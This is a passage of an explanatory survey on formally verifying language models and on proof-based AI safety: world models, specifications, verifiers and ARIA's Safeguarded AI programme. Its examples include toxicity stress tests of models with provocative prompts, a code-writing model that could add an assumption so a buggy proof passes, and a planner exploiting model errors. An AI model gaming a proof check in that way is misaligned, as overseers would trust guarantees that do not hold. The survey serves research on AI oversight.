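- G(submit → O confirmed).

The last two rules allow the assistant to open a customer's record only after an identity check and to submit the form only after the customer confirms it. All five rules refer to text a program can compare or events the bank's software records.

Research on specifications for language models has mostly focused on actions of this kind. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents and excludes work on chatbots that only converse. It defines a safety property as a temporal-logic formula about a finite sequence of actions, such as the requirement that authentication come before access to data. It still calls specification the bottleneck, partly because language models often mistranslate rules into formal languages.

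Even a correctly written rule can miss what the bank wanted. Suppose a customer writes, "I've moved from 12 Hill Street to 40 Mill Road", and the assistant enters 12 Hill Street as the new address. The entry appears word for word in the message, so it satisfies the third rule. The bank then depends on the customer to notice the mistake before confirming. If the bank later lets the assistant answer questions about mortgages in its own words, it will have to drop the first rule, and none of the other four requires the answers to be true.

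## Why verification tools do not reach large language models

Some rules for a language model are easy to write down. The bank could forbid its assistant from printing another customer's account number, and a short program could check any reply against the bank's records. Proving that the model obeys this rule is much harder, because a proof must cover every message a customer might type and every reply the model might give. Verifiers for aircraft networks take a region of inputs, bound the network's output over that region and compare the bounds with the rule. Choosing that region is the first difficulty in applying this method to a language model.

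### Regions of text

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. That is too many to check one by one, but it doesn't rule out a proof. Verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks for all of the infinitely many distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. This works because distances have a natural order. An aircraft at 1,650 feet poses much the same problem as one at 1,651, so a simple box describes a meaningful set of encounters.

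Text has no such geometry. "You can take these tablets with wine" and "You can't take these tablets with wine" are almost identical but give opposite advice. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" share only the word "a" but ask the same thing.

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings often get similar numbers. Researchers can draw a box around a sentence's embedding and verify a network's behavior for every point inside it. But most of those points correspond to no sentence, since there is no word halfway between "wine" and "water". *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch between regions of numbers and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap.

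They measured it on two sets of questions. One set contains thousands of ways to ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other contains medical questions. Each set also includes unrelated sentences. A language model represented each sentence as numbers, and a small network with 30 inputs then decided whether the sentence belonged to the group. Casadio and colleagues drew boxes around the known questions and tried to prove that the network classified every point in each box correctly. They also generated reworded and misspelt versions of the questions and counted how many fell inside any of the boxes:

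| Boxes | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 wide | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 wide | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Fitted around rewordings of each question | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small boxes were easy to verify, but only ten of the 11,209 reworded medical questions fell inside one. Making the boxes ten times as wide in all 30 directions multiplies their volume by 10³⁰, and most of the proofs then fail. Fitting each box around actual rewordings gave a better compromise. The share of fitted boxes that the verifier Marabou could prove rose to 11.7 per cent for the robot questions and 61.6 per cent for the medical ones, and training the network on such boxes helped further.

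A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. One of the robot questions was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about robots. If that sentence's numbers lie inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it.

The same researchers supplied VNN-COMP with safeNLP, its benchmark of small sentence classifiers. According to Ladner and colleagues, each network has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs, or about 4,200 weights. The proofs cover only these networks, not the far larger language model that converts sentences into numbers. If that model maps a new wording to a point outside every verified box, no proof covers it.

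Other researchers have avoided arbitrary boxes by listing permitted synonyms for each word. If every word in a 1,000-word prompt has five permitted versions, there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ combinations, and bound propagation can cover them all at once with a box for each word. This gives the region a clear meaning, but it contains only versions of a single original prompt, and the bank would need a proof for prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

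### How attention loosens the bounds

Even with a suitable region, a verifier has to bound what the network computes over it. Language models are transformers, and their characteristic operation is attention, which combines information from different tokens. For each token, the network scores every token it can draw on by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network then uses those weights to average other numbers calculated from the tokens.

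The multiplications cause the first difficulty. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier needs a flat upper bound on their product, as it needed a straight line above each ReLU. Two valid choices are

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second bound gives exactly −1, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. Using whichever bound is lower at each point would be more accurate, but the result would no longer be flat, and the number of cases would grow exponentially as the verifier moved through the network.

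In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two bounds instead and search for the best mixture for each product. They tested this on networks that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. With one layer, the method did about as well as an older one that always uses the same bound, but with six layers it could verify regions up to 3.6 times as large. This suggests that errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer, so reducing them matters more in deeper networks.

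Softmax adds another error. If two tokens' scores are always equal but can vary between −1 and 1, each token's weight is always one half. A verifier that keeps only a separate range for each score must allow for one score being −1 while the other is 1, so it computes a range of 0.12 to 0.88 for each weight. If the numbers to be averaged are 1 and −1, the true result is always 0, but the verifier's range runs from −0.76 to 0.76.

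A better formula for softmax can't remove this error. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives an efficient way to calculate the tightest possible bound from separate score ranges. It also proves that a tighter bound would need information those ranges leave out, such as whether two scores move together.

In tests on artificial attention problems, with 600 trials for each length, the bound proved the property in 18 per cent of trials with four tokens, 5 per cent with eight, less than 1 per cent with 16 and none with 32 or more. Part of this decline occurred because the longer problems were closer to violating the property. But the bound was also loose. With 128 tokens, the strongest attack still left an average margin of about 0.01 on the safe side, while the verifier's lower bound averaged −0.53.

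The results were better on real images. For a network that only had to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, using 16 tokens that each represented a patch of the image, the new bound raised the share of images proved robust from 20 to 78 per cent at one level of allowed change. With all ten digits and the same allowed change, the share rose from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent.

These errors compound through the remaining layers. As a rough illustration, if each layer made the range of possible values 20 per cent wider than it should be, it would be three times too wide after six layers and about two million times too wide after 80. Long before that, the verifier could not rule out any output. Splitting the region into smaller pieces reduces the error, as it does for small networks, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has far too many numbers to split along each one.

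### The sizes of verified transformers

Most proofs about transformers concern classifiers. Casadio and colleagues list two from 2020 and 2021 with about a million weights each. Some of the other models in their survey have up to about a billion, but the guarantees for those come from random sampling and hold only with high probability. The more recent proofs haven't closed the distance to language models:

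| Year | Transformer | Size | What varies in each proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Text classifiers listed by Casadio and colleagues | About 1 million weights | Word embeddings, slightly |
| 2026 | Review classifiers of Liu and colleagues | 1 to 6 layers | The embedding of one word |
| 2026 | Image classifiers of Rezazadeh and Davoodi | 1 attention block | Pixel values, slightly |
| 2026 | VNN-COMP vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, up to 76,000 weights | Colour values, by 1/255 |

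Dolcetti and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that new language models can have hundreds of billions of weights. The proofs about the image network VGGNet16 show that a large number of weights doesn't rule out verification, but that network has no attention layers. A useful proof about a language model would have to handle both many more attention layers and a much wider range of inputs.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi observe that researchers working on large language models have turned to other kinds of evidence, such as guarantees about programs wrapped around the model, statistics from sampled prompts, and checks on individual actions. None of these is a proof about everything the network can compute.

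### Following the reply token by token

The classifiers above run once and output a label, whereas a language model runs again for every token it adds. To check a region of prompts, a verifier would therefore have to follow every token the model might add next for any prompt in the region. If ten tokens were possible at each step, there would be 10²⁰ different replies after 20 steps.

The problem is easier for a single prompt, because anyone with the weights can calculate the exact probability of each next token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to bound the probability that a reply obeys a rule. Its verifier keeps a list of partial replies with their probabilities. At each step it takes the most probable partial reply, runs the model once to find the possible next tokens and adds the extended replies to the list. When a reply is complete, a program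 checks it against the rule.

Suppose someone asks the bank's assistant for another customer's account number. These invented figures show how the bounds would develop:

| Run of the model | Result | Probability of obeying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing known | 0 to 100% |
| 1 | The reply begins "Sorry" (70%), "Account" (20%) or something else (10%) | 0 to 100% |
| 2, after "Sorry" | The reply ends there nine times in ten, which makes 63% of all replies | 63 to 100% |
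| 3, after "Account" | The number follows four times in five, which makes 16% of all replies | 63 to 84% |

After three runs, the verifier has proved that the assistant discloses the number at least 16 per cent of the time. The remaining 21 per cent of the probability belongs to replies it hasn't followed to the end. It counts these as possibly good and possibly bad, so the bounds are correct whenever the engineer stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no other order resolves every reply above a given probability in fewer runs than following the most probable reply first.

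They tested five language models with 4 to 70 billion weights. In one experiment, the models had to continue a provocative text, with instructions designed to make them misbehave. The rule was that an automatic classifier must not score the continuation as toxic. For each of 300 prompts, the verifier tried to determine whether the model obeyed the rule at least 90 per cent of the time:

| Model | Proved below 90% | Proved at least 90% | Unsettled |
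|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. With the same limit on runs, a verifier that sampled whole replies could prove Llama-3.3-70B to be below 90 per cent for only 34 prompts. In a similar experiment with insecure computer code, between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts remained unsettled, depending on the model.

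This is a proof about a model with billions of weights. It avoids the earlier problems because the prompt is fixed, so there is no region to define and the verifier can run the network instead of bounding it. But the result covers only that prompt. If a customer adds "please", all the probabilities can change and the calculation has to start again. At two minutes per prompt, checking 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts is infeasible. Wadhwa and colleagues instead check a random sample from a larger set of prompts, which gives a statistical guarantee about the whole set.

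The method also works best for short, predictable replies. The experiments stopped each reply after 32 tokens, or 16 in a third task about leaked email addresses. Suppose a model chose between two equally likely tokens at every step. A verifier that followed every partial reply with a probability above 0.001 would run the model 1,023 times and reach only the tenth token. It would not have completed any 32-token replies, so the bounds would still be 0 and 100 per cent.

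Proving that a model often breaks a rule is therefore much easier than proving that it almost never does. A verifier can do the first by finding a few likely bad replies. But to prove that the bank's assistant discloses an account number less than once in a million replies, it would have to account for all but a millionth of the probability. In the toxicity experiment, the average bounds for Qwen3-4B were 68 and 91 per cent.

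Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which would greatly increase the number of possible outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues dealt with this by sampling the reasoning and bounding only the answer that follows it. In the code experiment, when the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer still had a proven risk above 10 per cent in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for another.

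### What complexity theory implies

Loose bounds and long replies limit particular methods, and better methods might overcome these problems. Theorems about computation could set firmer limits, but the relevant ones are weaker than they may seem.

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution. In verification, the proposed solution is a counterexample, which a program can check by running the network once. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In the standard example, 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes every clause true.

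A verifier could solve 3-SAT because an engineer can build the formula into a network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause above becomes

ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Each variable also needs units that calculate x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1 if x lies between them. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses this kind of translation to test verifiers for errors, since its designer knows the right answers in advance.

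Researchers often also concluded that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. That conclusion required more than NP-completeness. It relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in less than exponential time. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) briefly explains the hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation. Both refutations have proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step.

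Claims that verification must take exponential time have therefore lost this support, but verifiers are no faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

It is also unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem in NP has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If P and NP differ, no such algorithm can check every property of every ReLU network. This limit would concern the hardest networks and properties, and trained networks can be much easier to verify, as the VGGNet16 proofs show. NP-completeness is therefore a reason not to expect a verifier that is always fast, but it doesn't show that any particular language model is impossible to verify.

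A fixed language model with a limit on the length of prompts and replies has only finitely many possible conversations. A program could in principle check them all, so whether the model's behaviour has a given property is decidable, although the search would never finish in practice. People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a stronger limit. Under this theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. The theorem applies to arbitrary programs, which may run forever and use unlimited memory, so it does not rule out deciding the question for this kind of model.

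No general verifier can exist for agents that can write unlimited notes and run any program. Suppose such an agent's instructions are to run a certain program and delete a file when that program finishes. The agent will delete the file only if the program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but they have far too many states for a verifier to check them all.

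Even then, engineers can prove things about particular agents. An agent whose only tool reads files can't delete one, whatever it reads or writes in its notes. Similarly, in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned with human values, but propose building systems from components that already have proofs and ensuring that every run ends. Their argument removes a theoretical objection but leaves open the practical problem of finding such components and defining what to prove about them.

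### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

If checking every input takes too long and general bounds are too loose, researchers can instead find out how a network solves its task and base the proof on that. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a trained network.

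"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studied 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The simplest proof runs the network on each input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof becomes 64 times longer with each number added to the input.

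A shorter proof can use the network's method. Attention gives most of the weight to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A verifier can check how strongly attention favours larger numbers over smaller ones instead of trying every combination. But it has to assume the worst about everything this description of the method leaves out, so it proves a lower accuracy than the network really has.

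Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that the trade-off between a proof's length and the tightness of its bound depended on how well they understood the network. A more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of similar length. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that fitted no explanation. These had little effect on the network's answers, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all push in the same harmful direction, and these allowances add up.

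Later work has applied the idea to other small tasks. A paper presented in 2025, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned a mathematical operation on rearrangements of five objects. Its proofs took about a third of the time needed to check every input, and they established at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks.

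These results support the idea that understanding a network can shorten a proof, but the tasks were unusually favourable. Each had a correct answer that a program could calculate, and the networks were small enough for researchers to explain most of what they did. A proof of average accuracy is also weaker than a proof of a safety property, because a network that is right on 95 per cent of inputs could still be wrong on every input that matters to the bank.

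### When the weights change

A proof about a network applies only to the weights it was about. The two-unit network described earlier,

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

never exceeds 2 for inputs between −1 and 1. If further training changed the first term to ReLU(1.1x₁ + x₂), y would reach 2.1 and the old proof would no longer hold. A proof with a wide margin might survive a small change like this, but someone would have to check.

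Dolcetti and colleagues say a model needs to be verified only once unless it changes, and suggest methods that reuse parts of an old proof when it does. But language models change often. Developers retrain them to add knowledge or correct bad behaviour, customers adapt them to their own documents, and engineers round the weights so the models run on cheaper hardware. Each of these changes produces a different network. If a proof took two months and a supplier released a new version every month, each proof would be finished after its model had been replaced.

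## Whether a model of the world could make general AI provable

Language models are hard to verify because they are enormous, accept any text and change often. One way around this is to check what the model proposes instead of the model itself. An AI would submit a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small program would have to check the proof before anyone carried out the plan. The AI could then be any size, and its developers could retrain it without affecting the check. But a plan's safety depends on its effects, so the proof would need a mathematical model of the part of the world where those effects occur.

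### Checking a plan

Suppose an AI plans which power stations a small electricity grid will run for the next half-hour. The grid has 1 gigawatt (GW) of reserve power, which must be enough to replace any one station that fails. The AI proposes to run three stations at 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 GW. A checking program rejects this plan because the reserve can't replace the 1.2 GW station. The AI then proposes 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 GW, which gives the same total and passes. The check takes three comparisons, and it works equally well whether the plan came from a huge neural network or a person.

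Dalrymple and colleagues include this idea in a family of approaches they call Guaranteed Safe AI. Each approach has a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. In the example, the world model is the list of stations and the reserve, the specification is the rule about failures, and the verifier is the checking program.

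Most plans would need longer proofs, which can be very hard to find but are easy to check. One proof checker for the formal language Metamath has just 300 lines of code.

David Dalrymple, a lead author of the proposal, also started a research programme on it at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, writes the desired guarantee in roughly this form:

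for every starting condition C in I, Pr(unsafe outcome from C) ≤ p

I is the set of conditions the AI might plausibly face, and p is the highest acceptable risk. In one of Dalrymple's examples, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed who would not have been if the AI had done nothing, though "harm" still needs a definition.

A world model can represent uncertainty in two ways. If engineers know how often a generator fails, the model can include the probability of failure. If nobody knows the probabilities, as with much human behaviour, the model can list a range of possibilities, and the proof has to cover every one.

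Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world |
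| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 1: people judge the system by intuition | 4: a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognize some concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or higher, but a good verifier can't make up for a poor world model. The emergency braking proofs described earlier combined careful verification with a learned image generator, and they cover only the images the generator can produce.

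### The claim that only proof is enough

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI. They want chips that run only programs with safety proofs, and drones and laboratory machines that operate only after checking such a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may well find.

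That is correct for a computer whose every possible state the axioms describe. It is less convincing for a machine in the world, because a missing proof may only mean that an axiom is missing. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, nobody could prove that a 40-metre gap is enough without an axiom limiting how hard the front car can brake, because the proof would have to cover a front car that stops instantly. Real cars can't do this, so the lack of a proof would not reveal a danger. A proof also does not guarantee safety if one of its axioms is false.

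Tegmark and Omohundro expect most systems deployed this way not to be neural networks. AI would discover an algorithm, and other AI tools would rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) doubts that such code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that neural networks are better at learning but have no special advantage at running what they have learned. They may be right, but so far researchers can explain only small networks well enough to base proofs on the explanation.

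### Known physics and unknown biology

An older objection is that our theories of physics might change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a safety proof based on current physics would remain relevant after the next revision. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that current theories are reliable within known limits and a specification can require the system to stay within them. Omohundro similarly argues that the known laws cover everything in ordinary life, since the open questions concern things like black holes and the early universe.

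Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that even if we know the laws of physics, the main difficulty is turning them into a usable model. We have no complete set of rules for predicting what will happen in biology or society. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with the right rules, a prediction needs data about the starting conditions, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

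Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything. For example, a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k has the energy

E = ½·m·v² + ½·k·x²

where v is its speed and x its distance from the resting position. E never changes. If the weight starts 3 centimetres from the resting position and is not moving, it can therefore never get further away than 3 centimetres, however long it swings. The proof doesn't calculate where the weight will be at any particular time.

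Engineers can prove that a car always keeps enough room to stop. This kind of proof works when someone can find a quantity that stays within bounds and is closely related to the danger. Nobody has found such a quantity for predicting whether an unfamiliar protein will make people ill or how voters will respond to a message. A cautious model could allow for every response that might be possible, but then almost nothing could be proved safe.

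Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because the AI would only have to predict the results of the plan it chose, and could correct its mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves. An AI could also cause serious harm by accident, without predicting anything well.

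Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers studied particular threats directly.

A guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for a proof that covers n steps. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

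(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is 90 per cent, but if ε is one in 100,000, it falls to 35 per cent. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, and it would be very difficult to show that a model of human society is wrong less than once in a million steps.

### A power-grid controller

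An electricity grid is a favourable case for this approach. The grid's frequency, 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe, falls when demand exceeds supply, at a rate of about

50 × shortfall / (2 × stored energy)

The stored energy is the kinetic energy of the grid's spinning generators. Suppose, using invented figures, that it is 100 gigawatt-seconds and the frequency must stay above 49.5 Hz. If a station supplying 1 GW fails, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second, so batteries that replace the lost power within a second keep the frequency at about 49.75 Hz or higher.

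Dickson's objections are much weaker here than in biology. The relevant physics is well understood, and operators can measure the frequency and flow of power. People affect the grid mainly through their total demand, so the model can give a range for that demand instead of predicting when each person will use power.

The proof still applies only to the model. If two such stations fail together, the frequency drops to 49.5 Hz after one second and keeps falling, because the batteries can replace only one station. A monitor could compare the grid with the model's predictions and switch to a backup controller if they differ, as in the Simplex design. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest limiting how long an AI may run before it is verified again, so a half-hour plan would need a proof covering only that period.

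A capable planner can make errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose the model lists a cheap power station as available when it is closed for repairs. An AI that searches for the cheapest approved plan will tend to choose one that uses this station. A more thorough search is more likely to find plans that depend on such errors, even if the AI doesn't intend harm.

A neural network could also control the batteries directly, without submitting plans. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann suggests neural certificates for such cases. A certificate might be a function that measures how far the grid is from stable operation, with a proof that the controller always reduces this distance. An AI can train a second network to serve as this function, and a separate program then checks that it has the required property. This makes the proof easier to find, but the check still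 relies on the model of the grid.

### A request for a DNA sequence

Laboratories use synthesis machines to make DNA to order. Suppose someone asks for a sequence that could be part of a vaccine or of a dangerous virus. There are several rules that a machine could have to obey:

| The machine makes a sequence only if | What the proof needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| it is not on a list of known pathogens | A correct comparison program and hardware that nobody can bypass | The list omits a dangerous sequence |
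| an authorized body has signed it | The same, plus signatures that nobody can forge | The body signs a dangerous sequence |
| it is safe for people | A model of how any sequence could affect the human body | The model is wrong |

Engineers could plausibly prove that the software obeys either of the first two rules, though proving that nobody can bypass the hardware would be harder. No usable world model exists for the third rule. Hatfield-Dodds says it would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and points out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

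Tegmark and Omohundro did propose the third rule, when they wrote about AI that would design only sequences "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest both a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens and, more ambitiously, an AI that checks whether a sequence's risk stays below a cautious limit. Omohundro answered Dickson by defending the second rule, which could be applied with signatures from a regulator or a database of safe sequences. The second rule is much more practical than the third, but people would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

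A bound on the probability of failure is also less useful for general AI than for a grid. Dickson argues that a machine with a 1 per cent chance of making a pathogen would not be safe enough, and an attacker could keep trying. Equipment on a grid fails without anyone searching for the weakest point, unless the grid is also under attack.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Omohundro argues that proofs reduce the need for trust, because anyone can check one without relying on the expert or company that produced it. Dickson answers that a buyer also has to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine.

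Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that detect tampering and erase their cryptographic keys, so an altered machine can no longer identify itself as genuine. This could help, but the tamper detector is a physical device that would need its own guarantee. Ammann lists the problem among ARIA's open challenges.

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) suggested, among other projects, a smaller test of physical guarantees in the form of a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would both prove a design unpickable and build at least three copies by the end of 2026. Even defining "pick" is difficult, because the definition would have to cover tools that nobody has invented yet.

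### Proofs written by AI

The human labour that proofs require used to be one of the strongest objections to all of these proposals. The seL4 proof, for example, took 11 person-years. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon make such work much faster, and results in mathematics have since supported that prediction.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A month later, Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing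 the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. AI is also getting better at proofs about software, with success rates of 27 to 82 per cent depending on the programming language, according to Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025).

These results greatly weaken the objection about labour, but they don't resolve the objection from Dickson, who already expected AI to help with proofs and considered modelling the harder problem. Fermat's Last Theorem involves no measurements, whereas the grid proof used a value of 100 gigawatt-seconds for the stored energy. A proof checker would accept that value even if the real one were 50. The frequency would then fall twice as fast and reach the limit just as the batteries took over, even though every step of the proof was valid.

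Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could also help by writing world models as programs for experts to audit. Auditing could then become the bottleneck, because a team of agents might produce a model in a day that experts would need months to check against the world. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

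### How ARIA changed its programme

In 2024, ARIA planned to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. The plan had three parts, each meant to answer a common doubt. The first would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, to show that people can specify real-world safety. The second would train AI systems that were both verifiable and competitive. The third would use such systems in industry. One suggested demonstration was balancing an electricity grid.

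Dalrymple also hoped the programme would convince governments and companies to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. For this to work, the approach had to look achievable within 15 years and profitable along the way.

In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. The May 2026 plan gives the same reason and adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient to AI.

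The programme's first target is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment often communicates over the open internet. Ammann cites the HACMS helicopter as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, and expects AI to make such proofs practical for larger systems. The programme may later turn to energy, transport and medical devices before it ends in late 2027.

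The new focus avoids much of the difficulty of modelling the world, because software follows exact rules that engineers can write down in full, though ARIA does not give this as a reason for the change. A verified firewall could stop an intruder from sending commands to a power station. But it would still let through a harmful command from an AI with permission to send it, unless someone had also specified which commands are harmful.

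## What can be proved around a generative model

Although engineers can't specify everything a language model should say, they can specify what a program written by the model must do, how the server that runs the model must behave, and which actions the model may take through its tools. As with the plans in the previous section, a proof about any of these doesn't cover the network itself.

### Code that comes with a proof

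Suppose a bank asks a language model to write a function that transfers money, together with a proof that the function is correct. Let a be the sender's balance and b the recipient's. The specification requires that, if a is at least the amount to be transferred, then afterwards

sender's balance = a − amount, and recipient's balance = b + amount

The model writes both the code and the proof. If a proof checker finds a faulty step in the proof, the model has to try again.

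In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any step they invent, so invented steps only waste time.

A failed proof can also reveal a bug. Suppose the code reads both balances and then writes both new ones. If a customer transfers £100 from an account with balance a to itself, the code sets the balance to a − 100 and then to a + 100, so the customer gains £100. The proof fails because one balance can't equal both numbers. The model should make the function refuse such transfers, but it could instead add an assumption that the two accounts are different. The checker would accept the new theorem, and the bug would remain. Somebody therefore has to approve the specification, and the checker has to compare the proven theorem with the approved version.

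Even the approved version may be wrong. If a customer enters an amount of −50, the sender's balance rises by £50 and the recipient's falls by £50, so anyone can take money from anyone else. The proof is valid because the code does exactly what the specification requires, but the bank forgot to require a positive amount. The checker can't detect this because it compares the code only with the specification, not with what the bank intended.

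### Turning tests into proofs

Some software already has a partial specification in its tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the language model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification start-up.

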